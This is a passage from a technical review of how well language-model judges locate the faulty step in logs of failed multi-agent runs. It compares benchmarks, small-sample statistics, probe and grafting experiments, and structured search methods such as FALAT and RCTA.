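GPT-5.6 Sol found the faulty step in 51% of the short Who&When logs, 25% of the long ones and 17% of the LongRCA Bench sample. The tasks and labels differ as well as the lengths, so these results don't isolate the effect of length. Still, a good score on ten-step logs is weak evidence of how a judge will do on a 150-step run.

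### How much the small test sets can show

The new Who&When results cover 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the dataset. These counts follow from the percentages, since every score on the short logs is a multiple of 1/63 (52.38% is 33 of 63) and every score on the long logs is a multiple of 1/28 (25.00% is 7 of 28). Zheng, Wu and colleagues probably used the other half to train the classifiers they study in the rest of the paper.

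With so few logs, the scores are imprecise. These are the 95% confidence ranges for the best and worst of the five models:

| Logs | Result | Step accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best model | 33 of 63 | 52% | 40–64% |
| Short, worst model | 27 of 63 | 43% | 31–55% |
| Long, best model | 11 of 28 | 39% | 24–58% |
| Long, worst model | 7 of 28 | 25% | 13–43% |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the five models means very little. On the long logs, one more correct answer raises a score by 3.6 points. The improvement over 2025 is better supported, because even the lower ends of the ranges for the worst models (31% and 13%) are above every score GPT-4o got with the three original methods.

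Zheng, Wu and colleagues also tested seven small general models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which scored 8% to 22% on short logs and 0% to 11% on long ones. All five frontier models did better than all seven small ones on both sets, so size and general ability evidently help, even if they don't solve the problem. The researchers concluded that accuracy does not rise consistently with size, but that is true only among the small models, where one with 0.5 billion parameters beat one with 1.5 billion on the short logs.

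### Near misses

The TRAVERSE results for software engineering show in more detail how the judges went wrong. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often the judge identified the correct step, counting only failed runs in which it reported a mistake.

| Judge | Exact step | Within 3 steps | Recall | Precision | Exact step when it reported a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
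| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 60.3% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 60.9% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 73.6% | 58.2% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 66.2% | 63.7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62.1% | 65.3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 66.0% | 23% |

GPT-5.5's score rises from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the labelled step count as correct. On terminal work, it rises from 32.3% to 53.5%. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can roughly locate where a run goes wrong.

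Part of the increase, however, comes from counting more steps as correct. The median failed run in software engineering has 23 steps. In a run of that length, a random guess names the exact step 4% of the time, but it lands within three steps of a mistake near the middle 30% of the time. GPT-5.5 is therefore about 18 points better than guessing on both measures. Chance accounts for even more of the judges' scores of 76% to 84% within three steps on the science runs, which typically have about ten steps.

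A near miss can still save a developer time, since reading seven steps is quicker than reading 23. But in very long runs the judges often aren't close. On LongRCA Bench, the best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of runs and came within five steps in 24.7%. In the rest, it was further off or gave no valid answer.

### Noticing a failure without finding it

Judges are much better at detecting that a run went wrong than at locating the faulty step. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in 82.0% of the failed software engineering runs and identified the right step in 21.9%. For failed runs on terminal work, the figures were 97.8% and 32.3%.

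GPT-5.5 also raised many false alarms. Its precision of 60.9% on software engineering implies that it flagged about 161 of the 294 sound runs, or 55%. On terminal work it flagged about 80% of the sound runs, so a flag there was only weak evidence of a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error on software engineering. It flagged only about 17% of the sound runs, but it missed more than two thirds of the failures (recall was 31.7%). Each missed failure also counts as a wrong step, which explains much of the model's very low step accuracy. When Opus 4.6 did report a mistake in a failed run, it named the right step about as often as most of the other judges.

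This caution did not carry over to other tasks. On terminal work, Opus 4.6 caught 92.2% of failures but also flagged about half of the sound runs. On science, it caught 57.9% of failures and flagged none of the sound runs. Correcting for a judge's bias therefore requires measuring it on the same kind of task.

The judges' F1 scores were little or no better than the score from flagging every run, except on science. On software engineering, flagging every run scores 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 beat that, with 69.9%. On terminal work, the judges scored 82.4% to 88.2%, compared with about 86% for flagging every run. On science, they scored 65.8% to 80.0%, compared with 54%.

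Newer models may still have this problem: in Shen and colleagues' restart study, the two GPT-6 judges flagged nearly all of the successful runs.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Who&When is the best benchmark for following progress, because researchers have tested several generations of models on it. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was the strongest model without added structure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* tests GPT-5 on all 184 logs.

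| Judge | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the answer | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5, step by step, without the answer | 24.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 43–52% | 25–39% |

Step accuracy appears to have at least doubled on both sets since GPT-4o, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differ. On the short logs, GPT-5 reached 41.8% with a binary-search prompt, 17 points more than with a step-by-step prompt. The labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

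Progress on the short logs may be slowing. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven judges on all 126 short logs, twice as many as in the test of the five newer models. GPT-5.5 was the best of the eleven at 45.2%, and repeated runs with later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The judges scored far above random guessing, which is 11.9% in this test and 19.1% according to Zhang and colleagues.

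A score of 50% may also be closer to the limit than it seems. Chen and colleagues found that at least 21% of failures were too poorly recorded to diagnose reliably, and a judge that missed all of them could score at most 79%.

Scores on TRAIL show no such progress. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it with newer models in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, and GPT-5.5 had a joint score of 14.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 result comes to about 15.5% if every log counts equally. The 11% figure from 2025 is lower because it gives the small set of bug-fixing logs as much weight as the much larger set of research logs.

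A newer model with a single prompt did not clearly do better, but the tests differed in other ways. The newer judges opened parts of the log with tools instead of receiving all of it in the prompt. GPT-5.5 also reached 20.7% when further prompts told it to keep searching, so the models may still have improved.

The same paper reports results for TELBench, a set of 33 failed runs by web research agents. The judge has to mark the passage with the earliest harmful error. GPT-5.5 found it in 6 runs (18%) and Opus 4.8 in 3 (9%). With so few runs, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 34%, but both scores are well below those on the short Who&When logs.

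An older model can match a newer one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, one of the models in the original TRAIL test, with Sonnet 5 on about 311 logs from a set called ALFAgent. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them and Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. With the benchmark's own prompt, which also asks for the agent and the type of error, the scores fell to 50.8% and 51.4%. The prompt therefore affected the scores more than the choice between these two models did.

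### Whether frontier models still fail at this

The best judges find the faulty step in about half of the short Who&When logs, and GPT-5.5 found it in 63% of TRAVERSE's science runs, though there were only 38. Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models cannot locate failure is therefore now too strong for short logs. A developer could reasonably use a model's answer as a first guess and check it.

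The conclusion mostly holds for long runs, although the six TRAVERSE judges are no longer the newest models and their successors may well do better on software engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, found the faulty step in only 17% of the LongRCA sample (95% range 12% to 23%). That is far better than guessing, which succeeds less than 1% of the time on a run of 145 steps, but it is too unreliable for a system that acts on the answer without human review.

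Imperfect labels explain some of these misses. Two annotators who independently labelled the same LongRCA run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. Experts later settled the disagreements, but a careful human reader would probably still miss many of the final labels. GPT-5.6 Sol's 17% agreement with the labels should therefore be compared with a figure nearer 40% than 100%, but it is still less than half the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other.

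## Why the faulty step is missed

Researchers have proposed five explanations for why models miss the faulty step. The log may be too long, the symptoms may be easier to see than the fault, each step may look reasonable when read alone, the log may lack information the auditor needs, or the model may process the right information without using it in its answer. All five could be partly true, but they need different remedies, such as a stronger model, a fuller log or training on labelled errors.

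### Long logs

A judge reading a long log has more steps to choose from, and more text separates the fault from the evidence against it. In the invented log, the README that contradicts step 3 is one step away, but in a run of 200 steps it could be a hundred steps away.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues sorted the 1,140 runs of LongRCA Bench into five groups by length. DeepSeek V4 Flash, given the whole log at once, found the faulty step in 21.4% of the shortest logs (10 to 63 steps), 6.2% of the next group (64 to 129 steps) and 1.9% of the longest (221 to 728 steps). All six methods in the study did best in the shortest group.

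However, the short logs mostly come from different tasks than the long ones. Runs from two of the five sources, VitaBench (using online services) and WebArena Verified (using websites), average 55 and 59 steps, while software repair runs average 287. Comparing logs from the same source removes much of this difference. The researchers divided each source's logs into thirds by amount of text, and the table shows how often the same judge found the faulty step in each third.

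| Source | Least text | Middle | Most text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 10.1% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| VitaBench | 38.9% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| WebArena Verified | 15.3% | 25.4% | 10.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

On TravelPlanner and VitaBench, all six methods did worse on the logs with the most text than on those with the least. The other two sources show no clear pattern, and in software repair the judge found almost no faulty steps at any log length. The number of steps after the fault had no consistent effect either. On VitaBench, all six methods were most accurate when the number of later steps was in the middle of the range.

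The VitaBench result also suggests that length isn't the only cause. Accuracy fell from 38.9% to 8.3% between the first and second thirds, but the logs in the second third have at most 23,198 characters, a small fraction of what a current model can take in. Longer logs may come from harder tasks, or from agents that got lost, and their faults may be harder to find at any length. Researchers could separate the effect of length from these other effects by adding harmless steps to a log whose fault they already know.

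Rahman and colleagues write that longer logs are harder within each domain of TRAVERSE too, but their preprint has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. They also measure difficulty by the average distance between the judge's answer and the label, which tends to grow with the length of the log even if the judge guesses.

A model can still miss the faulty step when it has much less text to read. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method first selects steps that may contain the fault, then asks the model to choose among them. In a test on 200 runs, the selection included the text of the faulty step in 63.0% of runs, but the final answer was right in only 28.0%. In at least 35% of runs, then, the model was given the faulty step and didn't name it.

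### Errors that spread

One mistake often leads to others, and the later ones can be easier to notice. Rahman and colleagues had a label for every step in their software engineering and terminal runs. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Runs with any mistakes averaged 2.8 wrong steps in software engineering and 7.5 in terminal work. An auditor that flags only the most obvious mistake will usually pick a step after the original one.

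Later mistakes also tend to be more obvious. Rahman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the labelled mistakes by type. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first ones. An invalid command usually produces an error message, while a false belief, like the one at step 3 of the invented log, has no visible effect until the agent acts on it.

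Some of the clustering of errors probably comes from runs that went badly throughout, so the ratios of 11 and 14 don't prove that errors cause further errors. Suppose that 90% of runs contain no mistakes, and that in the other 10% every step has a 50% chance of being wrong, whatever happened before it. The next step is wrong 50% of the time after a wrong step, but only 2.6% of the time after a correct one, because most correct steps belong to runs without mistakes. The ratio is 19, although no mistake caused another. The real data are less extreme, since 45% of the terminal runs contained a mistake, but the published rates seem to pool runs with and without mistakes in the same way.

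Auditors tend to miss faults that occur early in a log. Chen and colleagues divided each log in TraceElephant into three equal parts. In runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the judge found 8% of the faults that occurred in the first part, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those in the last. The researchers suggest that an early planning error becomes visible only when later work fails, while a late fault often leaves a direct contradiction in the log. Accuracy was about the same in all three parts for the other two systems, so the pattern may depend on how Magentic-One works.

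The other result comes from 41 runs in LongRCA Bench where the fault was an instruction that one agent gave another. When the method did not specifically retrieve such instructions, 60% of the judge's answers pointed to a step after the faulty one, and the average answer was 32 steps too late. The judge often blamed the agent that carried out the bad instruction, or an even later step. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

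In Shen and colleagues' restart study, the judges' labels rarely fell near the first visible symptom, so a judge that names a step after the faulty one has not necessarily named that symptom.

The end of the log often doesn't show where the mistake is either. According to Rahman and colleagues, 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and terminal work ended on a step that looked correct (83.5% in their figure caption). About half of these are probably diffuse failures, in which the annotators marked no step as wrong, so the last step counts as correct by definition. If so, only about 41% of the software engineering failures with a labelled mistake ended on a correct step, compared with 78% in terminal work.

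An auditor also gets little help from the agent's own comments. In software engineering, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases, so their reasoning gave an auditor no hint of it. Agents doing terminal work usually noticed their mistakes, most often after an error message, and most judges located faults better there than in software engineering. The science runs don't fit this pattern, because the agents usually missed their mistakes but the judges did best. Those logs are much shorter, which may matter more than whether the agent noticed.

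### Steps that look reasonable one at a time

Some faults lie in how steps relate to each other. For example, an agent stuck in a loop might run a test, read the error, change a line and run the test again. Each step is sensible on its own, and only the repetition shows that the agent is making no progress. An auditor has to compare the steps to notice the loop, then decide which repetition counts as the faulty step.

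Rahman and colleagues have several categories for such faults, including repeating a failed action without meaningful change, reasoning in circles and redoing finished work. Repeated actions were among the most common faulty actions in their data. They do not report how well the judges located loops, so their categories show that agents get stuck in loops but not how many misses this explains.

A TravelPlanner run in LongRCA Bench shows how a chain of reasonable steps can carry a mistake forward. A user wanted a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. The search results listed prices for places to stay, but not the period they covered. At step 73, the accommodation agent began recording these prices as two-night totals, including $317 for the place it later chose. The planning agent used that figure in its budget, a checking agent approved it, and a managing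 agent corrected an unrelated error in the food budget.

These later steps were reasonable if $317 was the total for both nights. But TravelPlanner quotes prices per night, so two nights cost $634. With $596 for flights, the trip came to $1,230 before food. The human-labelled faulty step is step 73, which looks like ordinary note-taking.

The diffuse failures in TRAVERSE also consist of individually acceptable steps, but they can't explain why judges miss labelled steps, because they have none.

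If judges fail because they assess steps one at a time, showing them the whole log should help. In Chen and colleagues' tests, judges that read the whole log found the faulty step in 28.1% of runs, compared with 16.7% for judges that were shown one more step at a time and had to decide without seeing later steps. However, GPT-4o did better step by step in the original tests on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step prompts grew too long for the models, in which case prompt length would explain the difference. It is plausible that judges miss faults because each step looks reasonable, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the spread of errors.

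### Information missing from the log

An auditor may be unable to find a fault because the log does not record what input each agent received. Suppose the planning agent in the invented log sends the coding agent only its note that the dates put the month first. The coding agent's script is then a reasonable response to a bad instruction. If the coding agent also received the README, it missed a contradiction it could have caught. The script is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs to see the input to judge whether the coding agent was at fault.

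Chen and colleagues tested how much such information matters by removing parts of TraceElephant records and asking a judge to find the fault again. A full record contains what each agent wrote, everything it received, and information about the system, such as its design and the agents' settings. The judge could open different parts of the record with tools and was given the correct answer to the task.

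| What the judge received | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Step accuracy was 13 percentage points higher with the full record than with the agents' outputs alone, or about 29 of the 220 runs. Chen and colleagues report this as a 76% improvement, which is the relative gain. The difference was nearly the same for a judge that received the record all at once (28% with the full record and 16% with outputs only).

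This is the clearest experiment supporting any of the five explanations, because the runs and labels stayed the same. It may somewhat exaggerate the effect, since the parts the researchers removed included the task instruction. Unless the judge's prompt restated it, the judge with the least information also had to work out what the agents were supposed to do.

However, a lack of information can't explain most of these failures. With the full record and the correct answer, the judge still failed to find the faulty step in about 70% of runs. Letting it rerun parts of the system to check its guesses raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

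Judges can also have less information than the people who made the labels. LongRCA's annotators saw the result of the automatic check that had failed the run, but the judges received only the task and the log. In the travel example, the log did not show that prices were per night. A judge that hadn't learned TravelPlanner's pricing rule could flag step 73 as suspicious but could not confirm that it was wrong.

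### Information the model does not use

Zheng, Wu and colleagues propose that models often encode which step is faulty but fail to name it, which they call the "knows-but-won't-say" gap. Their evidence comes from a language model's hidden states. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns every token into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it.

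To test whether hidden states contain information about the fault, they trained linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The procedure has three stages:

1. The model reads each log once, without any further training. The researchers save the hidden state at the last token of every step, at two points in each layer.
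2. They label each saved state 1 if it belongs to the faulty step and 0 if it doesn't, and fit a separate probe at each point in the network. Since each log has only one faulty step, the training gives that step extra weight.
3. On a new log, the probe scores every step, and the step with the highest score is the answer.

The score of a hidden state x is

s(x) = w · x̂ + b, with x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

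where μ and σ are the average and spread of each number in the training logs, and w and b are the values that the probe learns.

A probe only reads the model, so the researchers developed "grafting" to change the model's answer. Grafting works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers first look for "locator heads", which pay the most attention to the faulty step when the model is about to answer. They treat the step each head attends to most as that head's prediction, and keep up to five heads whose predictions most often match the labels in the training logs.

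Next, they find up to five writer heads, the ones that contribute most to the step number the model gives, whether or not it is correct. On a new log, the locator heads vote, and the researchers adjust the writer heads to push the model's answer towards the winning step:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + β (‖z‖ / ‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ

Here zᵢ is the output of writer head i, vᵢ is the direction that most favours the winning step number, ‖z‖ is the size of the combined output of all heads in that layer, and β sets the strength of the push.

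The researchers tried both methods on Who&When with their seven small models. The table gives the step accuracy of three of them, with the best of three prompts for each. (The text of the paper misstates some results, including the best prompted score of one Qwen model, so these figures come from its results table.)

| Model | Logs | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | short | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
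| | long | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | short | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| | long | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | short | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| | long | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Probes and grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of logs. On the short logs, some of the differences are too large to be chance. The probe on the 7B model found 30 of 63 faulty steps, while the best prompt found 9. On the long logs, the probe found 8 of 28 and the best prompt found 2, which is much weaker evidence.

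### Whether the model really knows

These results show that the hidden states contain information that helps predict the label, but not that the model has recognised a mistake.

The comparison favours the probes because they are trained on dozens of runs from the same collection in which annotators marked the fault, while the prompted model gets only a written instruction. A fairer comparison would give the model the same labelled logs as examples, or train it on them. Grafting has the same advantage because the researchers used labels to choose its locator heads, although it needs no label for the log being tested.

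A probe could also succeed without detecting errors, because hidden states carry information about where a step falls in the log and which agent wrote it. The long Who&When logs come from Magentic-One, and when Chen and colleagues ran that system themselves, they found that its failures were concentrated in the early steps. A probe that had only learned to favour early steps might therefore beat random guessing.

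Knowing which agents usually fail can help just as much. On LongRCA Bench, always blaming the agent that fails most often in each source identifies the right agent 40.3% of the time, compared with 19.0% to 27.5% for the five existing methods. A classifier that sees only each step's position, length and agent name would be a useful control. Zheng, Wu and colleagues report no such control, so we can't tell from their results how much of the probes' accuracy comes from such shortcuts.

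They also do not say how they chose which point in the network to report results for. A model with 28 layers has 56 such points. If the probe at every point had a true accuracy of 15%, the best of 56 independent scores on 28 logs would typically be about 32%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real effect would be smaller, but choosing the best point on the test logs could explain some of the gap on the long logs.

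Grafting shows that a vote among a few selected heads is more accurate than the model's unaided answer. The model itself produces the final answer, but only after the locator heads have selected the step and the researchers have steered the model towards it. Their selection could also depend on position, so grafting doesn't show that the model recognised the fault.

In each of the three model families, the probes on the largest model did better than those on the smallest, on both sets of logs. This supports the researchers' interpretation, because a simple preference for early steps would probably work about equally well in models of any size. However, the differences amount to only a few logs, and grafting did not improve in the same way. It became less accurate as the Qwen models got larger, falling from 38.1% to 30.2% on short logs.

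The gap may also be specific to small models. On the short logs, the small models' prompted answers were close to random guessing, so they may have struggled to follow the instructions. On both sets of logs, the best prompted frontier models found more of the faults than any probe did, even though they had no labelled logs to learn from. The researchers did not probe the frontier models, so their results don't show whether those models also fail to use information they have.

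### Stronger models or labelled errors

If faulty steps are missed mainly because logs are long and errors spread, stronger general models should keep getting better at finding them, since they can connect distant steps and trace a symptom back to its source. When given whole logs from the LongRCA sample, Qwen3.5-35B, the smallest of the five models, found 3.5% of the faulty steps, DeepSeek V4 Pro found 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0%. These models differ in more than size, but their ranking fits this explanation. Stronger models should also be better at noticing loops, which requires comparing many steps.

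If the faulty step is missed because the log lacks information, neither a stronger model nor more training can recover the missing input. A trained auditor might still learn which agent is usually to blame and guess correctly more often, but fixing the problem requires recording more information in the log.

Only the idea that models already hold the information predicts that a modest number of labelled errors would turn a small model into a good auditor. The probe results fit this prediction, but they would look much the same if the probes had learned which steps and agents are usually at fault in this collection. A test on logs from an unfamiliar system would help to distinguish these explanations, because these patterns should carry over less well than an ability to recognise mistakes.

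Training on labelled errors could also help because a run can contain several wrong steps, and benchmarks differ on which one counts as the faulty step. A model can learn a benchmark's convention from the labels even if it gets no better at noticing mistakes.

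## Getting more from a general model by structuring the search

Developers can often improve a judge without training it, by changing how it reads the log. A program can split the log into parts, ask the model several smaller questions, and put distant steps side by side. On LongRCA Bench, the best method of this kind raised one model's step accuracy from 7.6% to 24.1%.

### Three basic ways to read a log

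Most of these methods build on the three prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025.

The judge can read the whole invented log in one call. The prompt then includes the README at step 2, the wrong note at step 3, the error message at step 7 and the change at step 8 that hides it. The judge has to trace the trouble at steps 7 and 8 back to step 3, but it may well pick step 8, the most blatant mistake.

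In the step-by-step method, the judge receives step 1, then steps 1 and 2, then steps 1 to 3, and so on. On each call, it checks whether the latest step contains an error. It should stop at the third call, because the note contradicts the README. If it misses the contradiction, it continues and will probably stop at step 5 or 8.

In binary search, the judge first sees all ten steps and chooses the half that contains the most critical mistake. It should choose steps 1 to 5, then steps 1 to 3, then step 3. But if the error message leads it to choose steps 6 to 10 first, it cannot go back, and the later calls no longer include the README.

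The table compares how much computation the three methods use when the judge answers correctly. The last column gives the number of tokens GPT-4o used on the long Who&When logs.

| Method | Invented log | 150 steps, fault at step 100 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 call, 10 steps read | 1 call, 150 steps read | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 3 calls, 6 steps read | 100 calls, 5,050 steps read | 87,720 |
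| Binary search | 3 calls, 18 steps read | up to 8 calls, about 300 steps read | 34,659 |

Reading step by step takes little compute when the fault comes early, but the compute grows with the square of the fault's position. The judge is also more likely to miss a late fault, because a false alarm at any earlier step ends the search. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of sound steps has a 94% chance of reaching a fault at step 3, but only a 5% chance of reaching one at step 100.

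A judge that reads the whole log at once is more likely to get close to the faulty step without finding it exactly than one that reads step by step. On the long Who&When logs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the fault 43% of the time when it read the whole log at once and 34% of the time when it read step by step, although it found the exact step more often when reading step by step.

That advantage has not held up with newer models. On the 200-run LongRCA sample, four of five models found more faulty steps when they read the whole log at once than when they read it step by step. On short Who&When logs, GPT-5 did much better with binary search than step by step. Developers therefore have to test the prompts on the model they plan to use.

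Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. The judge first read the whole log to name the responsible agent, then went through that agent's actions step by step. Step accuracy on the long logs rose from 7.9% to 12.3%, a gain of only two or three logs, and the combination used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading.

### Tracing an error to its source

*FALAT* tries to keep the judge from blaming a step that only passes on an earlier mistake. It has the model write down how the suspicious steps depend on each other. On the invented log, it would work like this:

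1. **Set expectations.** The model sees the task, the agents' roles and the wrong result, but not the steps. It lists what could go wrong, such as misread dates or missing rows. It then summarises the log at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps, say 3, 5 and 8.
2. **Label the links.** The script at step 5 uses the date format from step 3, so the model labels step 5 a follow-up and traces the blame back to step 3. Other labels mark new errors, corrections, repetitions, unrelated steps and dead ends. The model drops suspects whose effects never reach the final result.
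3. **Test the suspects.** The model keeps up to three steps. For each, it asks whether the error started there and whether correcting that step would have saved the run. It chooses the earliest step that passes.
4. **Check the neighbours.** The model argues for and against each step within two steps of its answer, and may change its mind.

FALAT has a separate prompt for each of six tasks, so analysing a log takes at least six model calls. It never reruns the agent, so the test in stage 3 is only the model's prediction of what would have happened.

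The method depends on finding the right links between steps. If the log does not record that the coding agent received the planning agent's note, the model may conclude that step 3 had no influence on step 5. It could then drop step 3 and identify step 5 as the faulty step. It can also miss a link between distant steps because it summarises the log in separate blocks.

With the model MiniMax 2.5, FALAT reached 46.0% step accuracy on the short Who&When logs and 25.9% on the long ones. With DeepSeek V3.2, it reached 38.0% on the short logs and 29.1% on the long ones, so the higher score for each length came from a different model.

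These results don't show how much the structure helped, because the paper doesn't test the same models with a plain prompt. Its plain-prompt scores, including Claude Sonnet 4's, come from earlier work on other models. Its only same-model comparison is with CHIEF, another structured method, which traces errors back through a graph of causes. FALAT beat CHIEF by 8 to 15 points on short logs and 8 to 19 points on long ones.

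The paper also tests FALAT with parts removed, using GPT-5.4 Mini. Without the three-level summary, step accuracy on short logs fell from 42.0% to 31.7%. Without the dependency labels it fell to 37.3%, so the summary seems to matter more than the labels. On the long logs, removing the labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, a difference of about two logs.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues later ran FALAT on LongRCA Bench with DeepSeek V4 Flash. FALAT found the faulty step in 2.8% of runs, fewer than any of the three basic prompts did. With other models, its results on the 200-run sample were mixed.

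### RCTA from start to finish

Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA) for logs too long to judge reliably in one reading. It takes the task and the complete log of a failed run, without the correct answer, and returns the responsible agent, the faulty step and the evidence for both.

| Stage | What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Split | A program cuts the log into m segments, each with at most 80 new steps and usually at most 32,000 characters. Each segment after the first also includes up to five earlier steps for context. | 0 |
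| Summarise | The model summarises each segment and lists suspicious steps. | m |
| Outline | The model combines the summaries into an outline of the run. | 1 |
| Retrieve | A program fetches the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps, starting with possible symptoms. | 0 |
| Add instructions | For each of these steps, the program looks for an earlier instruction from one agent to another and adds its text. | 0 |
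| Decide | The model judges whether the error was already in the instruction or arose later, then names the agent and the step. | 1 |
| Check | A program checks that the agent and the step exist in the log. If not, the model tries again. | 0 or 1 |

A log therefore takes m + 2 calls, plus one if the answer is invalid. The invented log fits in one segment and needs three calls. The average LongRCA log has about 182,000 characters, which usually means at least six segments and eight calls. An average software repair log needs about 17 calls.

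The added instructions help when one agent misdirects another. Suppose the planning agent tells the coding agent to read the dates as month/day/year. The final prompt would show this instruction next to the script, and the model could see that the script merely follows it.

In the 41 sampled runs where the fault was such an instruction, removing the instructions from the prompt lowered step accuracy by 27 points. Removing them made no difference in 39 other runs that contained instructions but had their fault elsewhere. Both groups are small.

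If the log doesn't record the instruction, RCTA must judge the script without it. The same can happen if a name is written slightly differently, because for agents that carry out or check work, the program adds an instruction only if the recipient's name matches exactly, including capital letters.

RCTA can also drop the faulty step earlier. In more than a third of the sample's runs, the retrieved text did not include that step, so the final call had to rely on the summaries alone.

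RCTA's answers also vary between runs. In three runs on the same 30 logs, its step accuracy was 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two runs named the same step in only 50% to 57% of the logs.

### Asking for more opinions

Voting is an obvious remedy for unstable answers. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentLocate, in which a judge proposes which agent and step were at fault and three evaluators review the proposal. Each evaluator reads the log, gives its own answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest total confidence wins.

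Suppose the judge names step 7 of the invented log. One evaluator names step 3 instead, with a confidence of 0.9, while the other two accept step 7 with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. Step 7 wins with a total confidence of 1.1 to 0.9. The evaluators normally use the same model as the judge and see its answer before giving their own, so they may well repeat its mistake.

AgentLocate then fine-tunes the judge on the evaluators' answers, so its headline results do not isolate the effect of structure. But Xia and colleagues also report scores for the untrained judge and the untrained vote, both using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

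| Logs | How the judge reads | Judge alone | Vote of three evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | all at once | 8 of 42 | 12 of 42 |
| | step by step | 7 of 42 | 10 of 42 |
| Who&When, long | all at once | 4 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| | step by step | 3 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The vote did better in three of the four comparisons, but by no more than four logs. It also needs three more readings of each log. Results on sets this small vary a lot. The full method's step accuracy on short logs was 38% with three evaluators, 21% with five and 36% with seven, and there is no obvious reason why five should be worse than three or seven.

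### Checking a suspected step

Other methods rely less on the model's own impression of each step. AgentRx (2026) checks a run against explicit constraints and bases its diagnosis on the violations. For the invented log, one constraint might be that the agent must use the date format in the README. Step 3 violates this constraint, whether or not the step looks suspicious. This approach can miss any fault that no constraint covers.

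Like TELBench, DRIFT concerns web research agents and looks for the faulty passage, or span, instead of the whole step. This helps when one step contains pages of text, but it gives the judge more places to choose from.

DoVer (2025) tests a suspected step by changing it and rerunning the agent from there. This is closer to the definition of a decisive error than asking a model to imagine the correction. However, it requires an environment that can return to its earlier state, and one successful rerun is weak evidence that the step was at fault.

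The made-up success curve for the invented log shows why. The agent still has a 55% chance of success after step 3, so someone who wrongly suspected step 4, the harmless check for pandas, could reword it, run the agent again and would probably see it succeed. To show that a change helped, they would need to run the agent many times both with and without the change.

### How much structure adds to the same model

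The LongRCA sample is the best test of structuring the search, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran each method with the same five models. The figures are step accuracy on 200 runs. For comparison, they include ECHO, a voting method that did best among the existing methods on the full benchmark.

| Model | All at once | FALAT | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.5% | 2.5% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
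| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.5% | 14.5% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% |

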